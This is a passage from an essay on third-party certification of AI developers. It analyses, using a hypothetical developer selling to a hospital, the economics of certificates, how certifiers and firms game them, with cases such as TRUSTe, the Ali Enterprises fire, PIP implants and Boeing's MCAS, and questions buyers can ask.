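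**Public purchasers** have started more cautiously. On 30 March 2026, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave two California departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies selling AI to the state. The order describes public purchasing as among the most powerful tools governments have to shape markets, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. But Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that vendors would attest to their own policies, which would be only a developer's declaration. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Meanwhile, the federal government was drafting AI clauses for one of its large families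 of purchasing contracts, according to *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*.

Investors want to avoid companies that are likely to have an expensive accident. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture capitalists in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors ought to value a certifier's opinion. The survey is small, though, and it records investors' beliefs rather than what they paid for.

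**Rival developers** might want proof that Firm D is being careful, because they could then be careful too without falling behind. Data Leverage suggests another motive. If customers wanted proof of which model produced an answer, it would be harder to undercut a developer with a cheap copy trained on its model's answers. But the blog also calls adopting any particular standard a collective action problem. The first developer to join bears the cost, and much of the benefit comes only when others follow. The best recent evidence that rivals are interested is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators, which is a smaller commitment than paying for a certificate.

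### When a certificate tells buyers something

A certificate is informative only if the gain from holding it is worth the money and effort of getting it for careful AI developers but not for careless ones. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can show employers who is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to finish.

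Suppose, as before, that the hospital pays $10 million for a model it believes is carefully made and $6 million otherwise. The certificate is then worth $4 million. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, and Firm D can expect to pass. Its competitor would pay the same fee but has only a 20% chance of getting its misleading logs past the auditors. If it could keep trying, and each attempt were independent, it would need five audits on average, at a total cost of $5 million. So

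$1 million < $4 million < $5 million,

and only Firm D applies. After paying $7 million for careful development, Firm D makes $2 million. The competitor spends $5 million on development, sells its model uncertified and makes $1 million. Being careful now pays better.

Both firms face the same fee, so only the certifier's strictness keeps the competitor out. Suppose an easy certifier opens. It charges $300,000 and passes three out of four careless applicants, so a certificate costs the competitor only $400,000 on average. Every developer now has a certificate. If half of them are careful and the hospital cannot tell the two certifiers apart, it will pay about $8 million for any certified model. The competitor makes $2.6 million, while Firm D makes nothing if it stays with the strict certifier and $700,000 if it switches. As more developers cut corners, the price falls towards the $6 million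 that an uncertified model sells for, at which point even the easy certificate isn't worth its fee.

The strict certifier's reports in this example are as accurate as ever, but it could save its business only by making its certificates easy to distinguish from the others. This is the practical argument for printing the certifier's name and the assurance level on the front of each certificate, and for hospitals learning what both mean.

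### What silence tells a buyer

One optimistic theory implies that developers would apply for certificates without being made to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it separately in papers published in 1981. It assumes that sellers know their own quality and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers are sceptical of any seller who stays quiet.

Suppose the values of different models to a hospital are spread evenly from $0 to $10 million. If no developer discloses anything, the hospital pays the average, $5 million. Every developer whose model is worth more than that will then prove its quality. The remaining models are worth $2.5 million on average, so developers with models worth more than $2.5 million disclose too. This continues until only the developer with the worst model hasn't disclosed. On this theory, Firm D's competitor would have to disclose, because buyers would otherwise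 take it for the worst firm in the market.

The argument weakens if proof costs money. Suppose a certificate costs $1 million. A developer with a $1.5 million model would keep $500,000 after paying for it, and does better by staying silent among the other weak models. The developer who is just indifferent has a model worth *x*, where

*x* − $1 million = *x*/2,

because a silent model is worth *x*/2 on average. This gives *x* = $2 million, so the worst fifth of developers stay silent. The hospital can no longer distinguish a model worth nothing from one worth almost $2 million.

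The theory also depends on buyers noticing that a certificate is missing. A busy purchasing manager may read a certificate that is in the file but draw no conclusion if there isn't one. Suppose such managers treat a silent developer as average and pay $5 million. The table gives the share of developers who stay silent.

| Cost of a certificate | Hospitals that notice a missing certificate | Developers who stay silent |
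|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | Almost none |
| $1 million | All | 20% |
| $3 million | All | 60% |
| $1 million | Half | 47% |
| $1 million | None | 60% |

Careful developers may have other reasons to stay silent. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its system's limitations also shows its weaknesses to regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs. A known risk that the firm did not fix can do it more damage than a risk it never wrote down.

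The hospital can infer almost nothing from a missing process certificate, because developers cannot yet buy one with a stated assurance level. It could infer more if most careful developers had one. Until then, the hospital could ask each bidder whether it has applied for any certificate and whether anyone refused it one. With a direct question, the manager does not have to notice what a bidder left out, and a bidder who lies in reply is in a worse legal position than one who kept quiet.

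### A market in which buyers can see safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety a market produces when buyers know what they are getting. The paper models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots, but the model also fits five companies that sell hospital assistants built on Firm D's model. Events happen in this order:

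1. Firm D decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each company separately.
3. Each company decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The companies compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of training examples. If Firm D uses *n* examples and a company adds *k* of its own, the company's cost for each unit it sells is

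*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *b* is the cost of the accidents that training could prevent, and β controls how quickly training prevents them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because Firm D's general examples are less useful for a particular product than the company's own. Accidents harm the companies, through lost reputation or penalties, but not Firm D. Tsoy also assumes the companies are alike, and that AI saves them some money but not enough for one of them to drive out the others.

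The main result is that competition makes the companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the company but not the industry as a whole. For example, with five companies, moderately similar products and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that total safety training is 53% above the level that would maximise the companies' joint profit, but 3% below the level that would be best for companies and customers together. However, more competition also reduces profits, and companies may then spend less on safety.

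Firm D, however, may invest too little. It pays for all its training but receives only part of the benefit through bargaining. With equal bargaining power, a subscription fee and ρ equal to ½, it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, provided the companies also do some training. The companies make up the shortfall, but each has to repeat work that Firm D could have done once for all of them.

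If an auditor requires a minimum amount of training from Firm D, the companies cut back on theirs, and total safety does not change until the minimum exceeds what they wanted anyway. A moderate audit requirement in this case saves the industry money but does not prevent any accidents. Larger fines for accidents do increase total safety. Both measures reduce profits, and Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow the adoption of AI or drive Firm D out of the market. Moving existing liability from the companies to Firm D only raises the access fee.

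Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly and, more importantly for certificates, that the companies know before they negotiate how much safety training Firm D did. If they did not know, Firm D's fee would not depend on how much it did, and it would have no commercial reason to do more than the minimum. A certificate that truthfully stated the amount would give it a reason. So the paper is best read as describing the market that a good certificate might create, and Firm D can underinvest even in that market.

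### Harm that no buyer pays for

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. An appendix adds harm to the companies' customers, but not harm to people who never chose the product.

Suppose Firm D could spend $500,000 to make its model much less useful to somebody trying to make a pathogen. Millions of people would be slightly safer, but hardly any of them are the hospital's patients, so the hospital might reasonably value the precaution at $20,000. With a perfect certificate, the hospital would know whether Firm D had taken the precaution, and it would still pay only $20,000 for it. Unlike Akerlof's used-car buyers, the hospital would have all the information it needs, but it would have little incentive to pay for the safety of people who aren't its patients.

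Certificates could even make this slightly worse. If hospitals reward Firm D for removing patient records but not for making pathogens harder to produce, a sensible manager will move staff from the pathogen work to removing patient records.

A government buyer is a partial exception, since the people at risk include its voters. California could require every AI supplier to make a claim about pathogens, even though its state hospitals would gain little from it. For private sales, someone other than the buyer has to provide the incentive.

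### Choosing an inducement

**Purchasing rules** are the quickest to introduce, because a company or state agency can write one without waiting for a legislature. But purchasing staff usually just need a valid certificate on file, so the cheapest one will do. If the hospital demands a certificate but pays only $8 million, Firm D breaks even after a $1 million audit, while a competitor with an easy certificate makes $2.6 million. Buyers should therefore specify in the rule which claims and what assurance level they require, and expect to pay for them.

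**Legal weight** is a weaker incentive than it sounds. California's new law lets a court treat some audits as relevant evidence. If Firm D has a 1% chance of a $20 million judgment, its expected loss is $200,000. An audit that reduced this expected loss by a quarter would be worth $50,000, a twentieth of the audit's cost. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) raised the possibility of giving certified systems a "safe harbor" from liability. Full protection would be worth $200,000 to Firm D, but $800,000 to a careless competitor with a 4% chance of the same judgment. The offer would therefore appeal most to careless firms, which should not get it.

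Market access is the strongest incentive to get certified. If nobody may sell an uncertified model, a developer that has already built a model needs a certificate to earn anything from it. A single large customer that refuses to buy uncertified models creates the same incentive for developers that want to sell to it.

Stronger incentives also make it more tempting to apply with a bad model. A careless developer will pay for a $1 million audit if its chance of passing, multiplied by the value of the certificate, is more than $1 million.

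| Inducement | Value of a certificate to a careless developer with a finished model | Chance of passing above which it will apply |
|---|---|---|
| A higher price | $4 million | 25% |
| A higher price and full legal protection | $4.8 million | 21% |
| No sale without a certificate | $10 million | 10% |

A certifier that wrongly passes 20% of careless applicants would be good enough for the first row and just good enough for the second. Under the third, careless developers would apply in large numbers and one in five would pass. Nobody yet knows the false-pass rate of AI certifiers. It would be sensible to start with buyers who pay extra for certified models and to measure the rate with repeat assessments and planted errors. Certificates would then become compulsory only if the rate is low. Compulsion may still be necessary eventually, because it is the only one of the three that reaches careless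 developers whose customers don't care about certificates.

### Whether labels change behaviour

Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to the objection that customers will not care about certification. They accept that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. They write that a signal remains "informationally interesting but commercially weak" outside the systems people already use to make decisions, so they propose building certification into those systems, such as purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance pricing and official recognition.

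This is sound advice, but most of the objection still applies, because the advice implies that certificates will matter once important buyers decide to require them. Data Leverage similarly accepts that readers who doubt consumers will care may be right, and points to business customers, who have more bargaining power.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want a different certificate from Firm D's. They would certify the outcomes of deployed systems, including benefits, because they think evidence about process does not show how a system affects people. A hospital would surely prefer such a certificate if it could get one. But the outcomes occur after the hospital has bought the model, so a process certificate would still be useful at the time of purchase.

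They rated ten existing AI standards and tools and found that only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, gave the market a strong signal. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "None", which seems too harsh, since Microsoft had already made it a condition of some contracts. The rating also seems inconsistent with their view that SOC 2 became effectively compulsory, without any law, because business customers demanded it. Microsoft's requirement could have the same effect on ISO/IEC 42001.

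SOC 2 is the best comparison offered, because it shows that purchasing departments can create demand. But no figures are given on whether companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer security breaches, so the example doesn't show that the demand improved security.

The second comparison is LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A building earns points in several categories and can reach one of four levels without doing well in all of them. NTIA cites more than 185,000 LEED projects. It also repeats Energy Star's own claims that the programme has prevented 4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions since 1992 and saves a typical household about $450 a year. The LEED figure measures participation, and the Energy Star figures do not separate the label's effect from that of efficient appliances, some of which people would have bought anyway. If 80 out of 100 buyers of labelled refrigerators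 would have chosen equally efficient ones without the label, the label accounts for a fifth of the savings.

LEED's points system would also need changes before anyone used it for AI, because it lets a building make up for poor insulation with efficient plumbing. That trade-off is reasonable for buildings, but an AI developer should not be able to make up for a failed test of dangerous capabilities with good documentation.

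The third comparison is medicine, where researchers rank evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reasonably use this ranking to argue that a certificate could have several levels of evidence. But we can learn little from medicine about voluntary demand for certificates, because drug companies run large trials mainly to get permission to sell.

Even careful attempts to measure a label's effect can mislead. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% afterwards. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2019 and found no clear effect on illness. They attributed the apparent improvement largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. A restaurant grade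 is also much easier to notice and understand than a statement about training data.

A hospital purchasing group could run a better test for AI by attaching certificates to the bids that only a random half of its members receive, then comparing which models the two halves choose and what they pay. If the choices were the same, Firm D would know not to spend $1 million on an audit for those customers.

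## How certificates are gamed and how to tell

Once buyers pay more for certified models, careless developers also have a reason to get a certificate. What the hospital can conclude from the certificate in Firm D's bid depends on how many careless developers get certified and how many careful ones apply.

### What a pass tells the hospital

Suppose 600 of 1,000 developers are careful and all 1,000 apply. The certifier passes 95% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones, so 570 careful and 120 careless developers end up with a certificate. The chance that a certified developer is careful is then

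570 / (570 + 120) ≈ 83%,

which is a useful improvement on 60%.

Now suppose the certifier passes 80% of careless applicants, and that 80% of careless developers apply but only 40% of careful ones do, perhaps because they think their reputation is enough. Then 228 careful and 256 careless developers get a certificate, and the chance that a certified developer is careful falls to 228/484, or 47%. The hospital would have done better to pick a developer at random, and better still to pick one without a certificate, since 72% of those are careful.

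| Who applies | Careless applicants who pass | Certified developers who are careful | Uncertified developers who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 83% | 10% |
| Everyone | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 40% of careful, 80% of careless | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| 40% of careful, 80% of careless | 80% | 47% | 72% |

A lenient certifier or a bad set of applicants makes the certificate less informative, but in this example it takes both to make it misleading. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the general rule that a certificate is evidence that a firm is trustworthy only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy firms, counting those that never applied. In the last row, 38% of careful developers and 64% of careless developers hold one. With those applicants, the certifier would have to fail more than half of the careless ones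 before a certificate was evidence that a developer was careful.

### When the wrong firms apply

Economists call it adverse selection when the firms with the most to hide tend to be the ones that seek a certificate, or a lenient certifier. Edelman found an example among website privacy seals. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal to show customers on registration and checkout pages.

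Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software visited websites automatically. It entered a different email address in every web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched these ratings to the seal companies' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited websites.

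| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test, and they may also be more likely to buy seals. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with web forms or downloads, and found a smaller gap.

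TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of distrust. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, and that a third had never had a seal and was on its list because of a database error. It was fair to complain about one mistake in four examples. But if members had been untrustworthy at the same rate as other sites, 23 of the 924 would have had bad ratings. SiteAdvisor gave bad ratings to 50, so 27 of those would have to be wrong for members to match other sites.

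A better explanation is probably that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict junk mail or spyware, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. One member, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and signing up with a single email address led to 485 messages a week. Its customers presumably cared more about the junk mail than about whether the site had a privacy policy.

An outsider could have spotted the problem without any software. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement over charges that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised.

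None of the seal's 28 members in January 1998 later earned a bad rating, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is rough because Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and applied recent ones to the old member lists. He suggests that the seal got its good name from the reputable companies that joined first, and that users were slow to notice when worse companies followed. The first AI developers to get process certificates may well be careful too, but buyers should not assume that later ones will be.

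The obvious countermeasure is a stricter certifier. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a good record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Its members look better in the table, but with only three bad sites this could be luck. Edelman writes that the good result still holds when he looks only at complex sites, but his own estimate for those sites is negative, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine was also slow, having issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman checked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

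Edelman also suggests making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and having them or a regulator publish complaints. Publishing complaints is inexpensive, and AI certifiers could start now. Repeating his study for AI would be much harder because there are so few developers. If 40 developers had certificates, about two would be bad at TRUSTe's rate and one at the ordinary rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

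### A safe factory on paper

On 11 September 2012, more than 250 people died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that two inspectors had visited the factory, and that the certificate meant it met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety.

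Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* summarises a federal inquiry's findings. The factory had no fire alarms, both exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about working conditions. The campaign group criticises the auditing industry, but these details come from the inquiry and press interviews.

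RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, replied that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. This could be true of the locked doors, which somebody could have unlocked for the inspectors. It is a less convincing explanation for the mezzanine, which the owners would have had to build in those two months.

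In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that the court also gave the factory's four gatekeepers life sentences but did not sentence the owners. Working exits would have let more people escape, whoever started the fire.

SA8000 audits relied heavily on documents. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes certification as following an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. Firm D's claims have to avoid this gap between form and practice. But even the documents could have raised suspicion, because a factory that hides most of its workers from the government may be hiding other things as well. Police investigators estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building when the fire started,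 while the factory had registered only 268 people with the provincial social security institution. An auditor who counted the workers and compared the total with the register would have found about four in five unregistered.

Buyers could have asked who inspected the factory. The organisation behind SA8000 left inspections to certification bodies, which a sister organisation accredited. RINA was one of these bodies, but it subcontracted the Ali Enterprises audit to RI&CA, a local company without that accreditation. RI&CA also had an unusually high approval rate in Pakistan, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. A high rate is a reason to ask how many applicants a certifier has failed, though it does not prove that the certifier is lenient, since its applicants might be very good.

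After the fire, the organisation behind SA8000 banned the subcontracting of audits in Pakistan. The ban makes it clearer who is responsible, but an accredited inspector can also miss a door that is usually kept locked if someone unlocks it for the visit. Private interviews away from the factory would help, but only if workers believe that nobody will find out what they said, and Ali Enterprises' workers had reason to fear for their jobs.

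After the fire, the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, cited the SA8000 certificate in its defence. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) also said an independent company had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained. The owners' lawyer cited the certificate too, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer. KiK could point to the certificate whether or not the exits worked, so it had less reason to check them. Clean Clothes Campaign goes further, arguing that the certificate left neither KiK nor the owners with an incentive to make the factory safer. That is too strong, because the owners still stood to lose their factory.

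In 2018 a coalition of eight organisations filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The coalition alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect and act on safety and labour abuses (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018).

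### Hiding things from the certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had approval to fill its implants with a medical silicone gel, but for years it fraudulently filled many of them with a cheaper industrial one. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and inspected it regularly. About 300,000 women received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Employees hid the unapproved gel before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

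The evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. A company that makes thousands of implants has to buy a matching amount of gel, and a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland never examined the business records or had the implants tested. Comparing Firm D's chip bills with its training logs is the same check.

Courts disagreed about whether it should have. In the German patient's case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The European court left damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court dismissed the patient's claim a few months later.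 In 2020, however, that German court held in another patient's case that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

A French commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, but France's highest court ordered a new hearing, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the certifier had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud in 2013.

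The 2017 ruling gives certifiers an incentive to look at fewer records. If a certifier's duty to investigate starts when it sees something suspicious, the duty is less likely to arise when it looks at less. A certification contract for Firm D should therefore list the records that the certifier must examine every time.

European law now requires unannounced audits of manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years, along with tests of samples. This would have made PIP's fraud more difficult. But at the minimum frequency, a company that cheats for a single year has about a 20% chance of a surprise visit during that year. Surprise visits are also less useful at an AI developer, where the important records are on servers and there is no physical evidence like PIP's gel for inspectors to find. Fingerprints that the developer publishes during training do more to stop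 it from tidying its records before an inspection.

### Employees who certify their own employer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers such as Boeing appoint employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays their salaries.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

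During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's stabiliser (part of the tail) from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in 2019 that certification documents had not kept up with changes to the system. As a result, FAA staff did not have complete information about what they were approving. An outsider with access could have checked whether Boeing had updated the safety analysis after changing the design.

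Another sign was an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf and responded, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. These employees often knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, but many worried about what might happen if they reported a problem.

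Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. The company withheld information from the part of the FAA that set pilot training, so delegation alone doesn't explain what went wrong.

A law passed in December 2020 limited what the FAA could delegate on critical systems and prohibited managers from interfering with employees who act for the agency. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised to reduce the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, for instance in decisions about pay.

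AI certifiers will be under pressure to delegate too. Firm D's engineers understand its graders far better than a visiting inspector does, and letting them run the checks for claim 4 would save weeks. Delegating routine work is reasonable if the certifier repeats some of it. The certifier should do the new and critical parts itself and ask for a list of everything that changed after Firm D wrote its safety analysis. It still needs at least one person who can understand the list. The FAA's difficulty was partly a shortage of such people.

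### Invented evidence

A certifier can also sign a report on work that nobody did. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC found that staff had copied paperwork from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented it as new. They had also recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop practising before the SEC.

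A more recent accusation is closer to AI certificates, but it is unproven. The startup Delve promised to use AI agents to get companies through security standards such as SOC 2 in days instead of weeks or months. It claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In March an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

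The Tech (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, chief executive Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and Delve dropped some audit firms and offered customers free new audits. Kaushik admitted to poor work, but not to fraud. Reporting an accusation does not confirm it, so Delve can't count as a documented case.

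IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) offers advice that is sensible whether or not the accusation is true. It suggests asking whether the auditors designed and ran their own tests, and whether anyone wrote the conclusions before the evidence was collected. It also warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may face legal consequences themselves.

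Comparing reports from different companies is another good check. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, repeats the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Chio runs a company that sells risk-management software, so he has something to gain from doubts about SOC 2. Similar reports can also have an innocent explanation, since auditors use templates and many small software companies have similar systems. Identical test results, sample sizes and exceptions at unrelated companies would be much harder to explain than identical descriptions of the standard. But a customer usually sees only one report, so someone has to collect them, and confidentiality agreements make that difficult.

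Accountants guard against gaming through peer review, in which one firm reviews another's work. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, requires firms in its peer review programme to be reviewed every three years. According to Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, from a company that sells software in this market, a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, membership shows only that the firm has joined. A new firm issuing 20 reports a month could issue 360 before its first review.

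Nearly all AI certifiers will be new firms, so their first few reports are the ones to check. A licensing authority could, for example, repeat part of each new certifier's first three assessments, then switch to random checks like Gujarat's.

### The same incentives in AI

Most ways to misuse a process certificate don't require anyone to lie. Suppose Firm D's competitor sells three models and developed the smallest one carefully, because that was cheap. It has that model certified and puts the seal on its home page. The certificate is true, but a hospital buying the largest model might easily think it was certified too. The hospital can catch this crudest form of misuse by comparing the model named on the certificate with the one named in the contract. The comparison doesn't help when the scope leaves out something the hospital never thought to ask about, such as the later training that adapted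 the model to medicine. The auditor's list of exclusions ought to mention that training, so the hospital has good reason to insist on seeing the list.

A developer that trains many models can also choose which one to submit. Suppose 60% of developers are careful, and a careful developer's training run has a 95% chance of meeting the certified claim, while a careless developer's has a 20% chance. If each developer trains one model, a certified developer has about an 88% chance of being careful. If each trains ten and submits one that meets the claim, 89% of careless developers will have a model to submit, and the chance falls to 63%. The hospital would then learn almost nothing about the developer from the certificate, though the certificate might still be accurate about the model.

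Developers abandon runs for good reasons, so a high number of abandoned runs is not suspicious on its own. The certifier needs to know how many runs there were and why the developer chose this one. Requiring developers to register each run before it starts, as medical researchers register trials, would help, though the register would still miss runs that developers didn't log.

Firms may also be tempted to work on passing the test instead of reducing the risk, like the manager who moves staff off the pathogen work because hospitals won't pay for it. MaxMoolah's flood of email was the equivalent for privacy seals. Firm D can end up neglecting the other dangers without anyone deciding to, just because managers set a deadline for the certificate.

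A certifier can check whether a model's score on the listed questions overstates its performance by writing new questions that measure the same ability and comparing the scores. Suppose Firm D's model fails 1% of the listed questions. It should fail about two of 200 new questions of the same difficulty, so 20 failures would be strong evidence that the listed score was overstated. However, good questions are expensive to write, and each set is new to the developer only once. They also cannot measure a danger that the certifier has not thought of.

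The last misuse, usually by the buyer, is to read a certificate about training as a description of behaviour. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose certifying separate facts about an AI agent in use, such as what data it collects, which tools it can reach and how much autonomy it has. They attach these facts to a particular instance of the agent, because two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently. An assistant that only summarises notes and one that can change prescriptions might both run on Firm D's certified model. The hospital should want to know which it is buying, but Firm D's certificate does not include that information.

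Mistakes of this kind will matter more if certificates start to carry rights. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a scheme in which an online platform could not refuse an AI agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent was certified for requirements such as user authorisation, data minimisation and security. In the paper's simulations, which Zhang and Xu describe as illustrative, this works better than letting either the platform or the user decide alone. The certificate would protect honest agents from platforms that want to shut out competitors. But it would also limit a platform's freedom to refuse an agent it distrusts, so the platform would bear the consequences of a certifier's mistake. If such a scheme accepted process certificates as proof of good behaviour, platforms would have to admit agents whose behaviour nobody had examined.

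### Questions to ask about any certificate

The hospital could ask Firm D and its certifier these questions in an afternoon. A refusal to answer is also informative, provided the hospital asks every bidder the same questions.

1. **Which model does the certificate cover?** The answer should be a version and a fingerprint that match the contract. A company name or product family is not enough.
2. **What is the exact claim, and what does it leave out?** If the answer includes "safe" or "responsible", ask what evidence would have shown the claim to be false.
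3. **Who did the work?** Ask for the organisation that examined the logs, its accreditation and the people's qualifications. At Ali Enterprises, the name on the certificate was not that of the company that visited.
4. **Which evidence did the certifier collect itself?** Anything Firm D supplied should be marked as such, including tests that Firm D's employees ran for the certifier.
5. **Did the certifier compare Firm D's account with something Firm D did not write?** Chip bills, electricity use and supplier invoices are good examples.
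6. **What did Firm D know in advance?** Ask whether it knew the dates, the test questions and the samples, and whether it chose the employees for interview.
7. **How many other models did Firm D train, and how many certifiers did it approach?** One pass after one attempt is better evidence than one pass after ten.
8. **How many applicants has the certifier failed?** If it has never failed anyone, its certificate shows mainly who applied.
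9. **What happened to past complaints?** Thousands of complaints and no changes should worry a buyer, and so should a certifier with no way to receive complaints.
10. **Who chose the certifier, who paid it, and what else does it sell to Firm D?** The fee is also worth asking about, because a very low one suggests that somebody skipped work.
11. **What has changed since the certifier finished?** New training, new filters and new tools all count, even if Firm D considers them improvements.
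12. **What does the certifier owe the hospital if it was wrong?** TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, and BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability. A certifier that will not let anyone rely on its work has answered the question.
13. **What is the hospital about to assume that nobody checked?** If a doctor is going to act on the model's advice about doses, somebody has to test that advice, whatever the certificate covers.

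## Keeping a certificate current and withdrawing it

Suppose Firm D gives good answers to all thirteen questions in January, and the hospital buys the model. By December Firm D will probably have changed it several times, so the certificate may describe a model that the hospital no longer uses.

### How a true certificate goes out of date

In March, Firm D trains the model further on new medical guidelines. The certificate is still accurate about the old weights, but claim 5 (that the deployed weights are the audited weights) is now false. In May, Firm D connects the model to the hospital's prescription system. All five claims would still be true after this change if the weights stayed the same, but the hospital was relying on a model that could only write text. In July, somebody loosens a safety filter, which would invalidate any certificate that covered filters.

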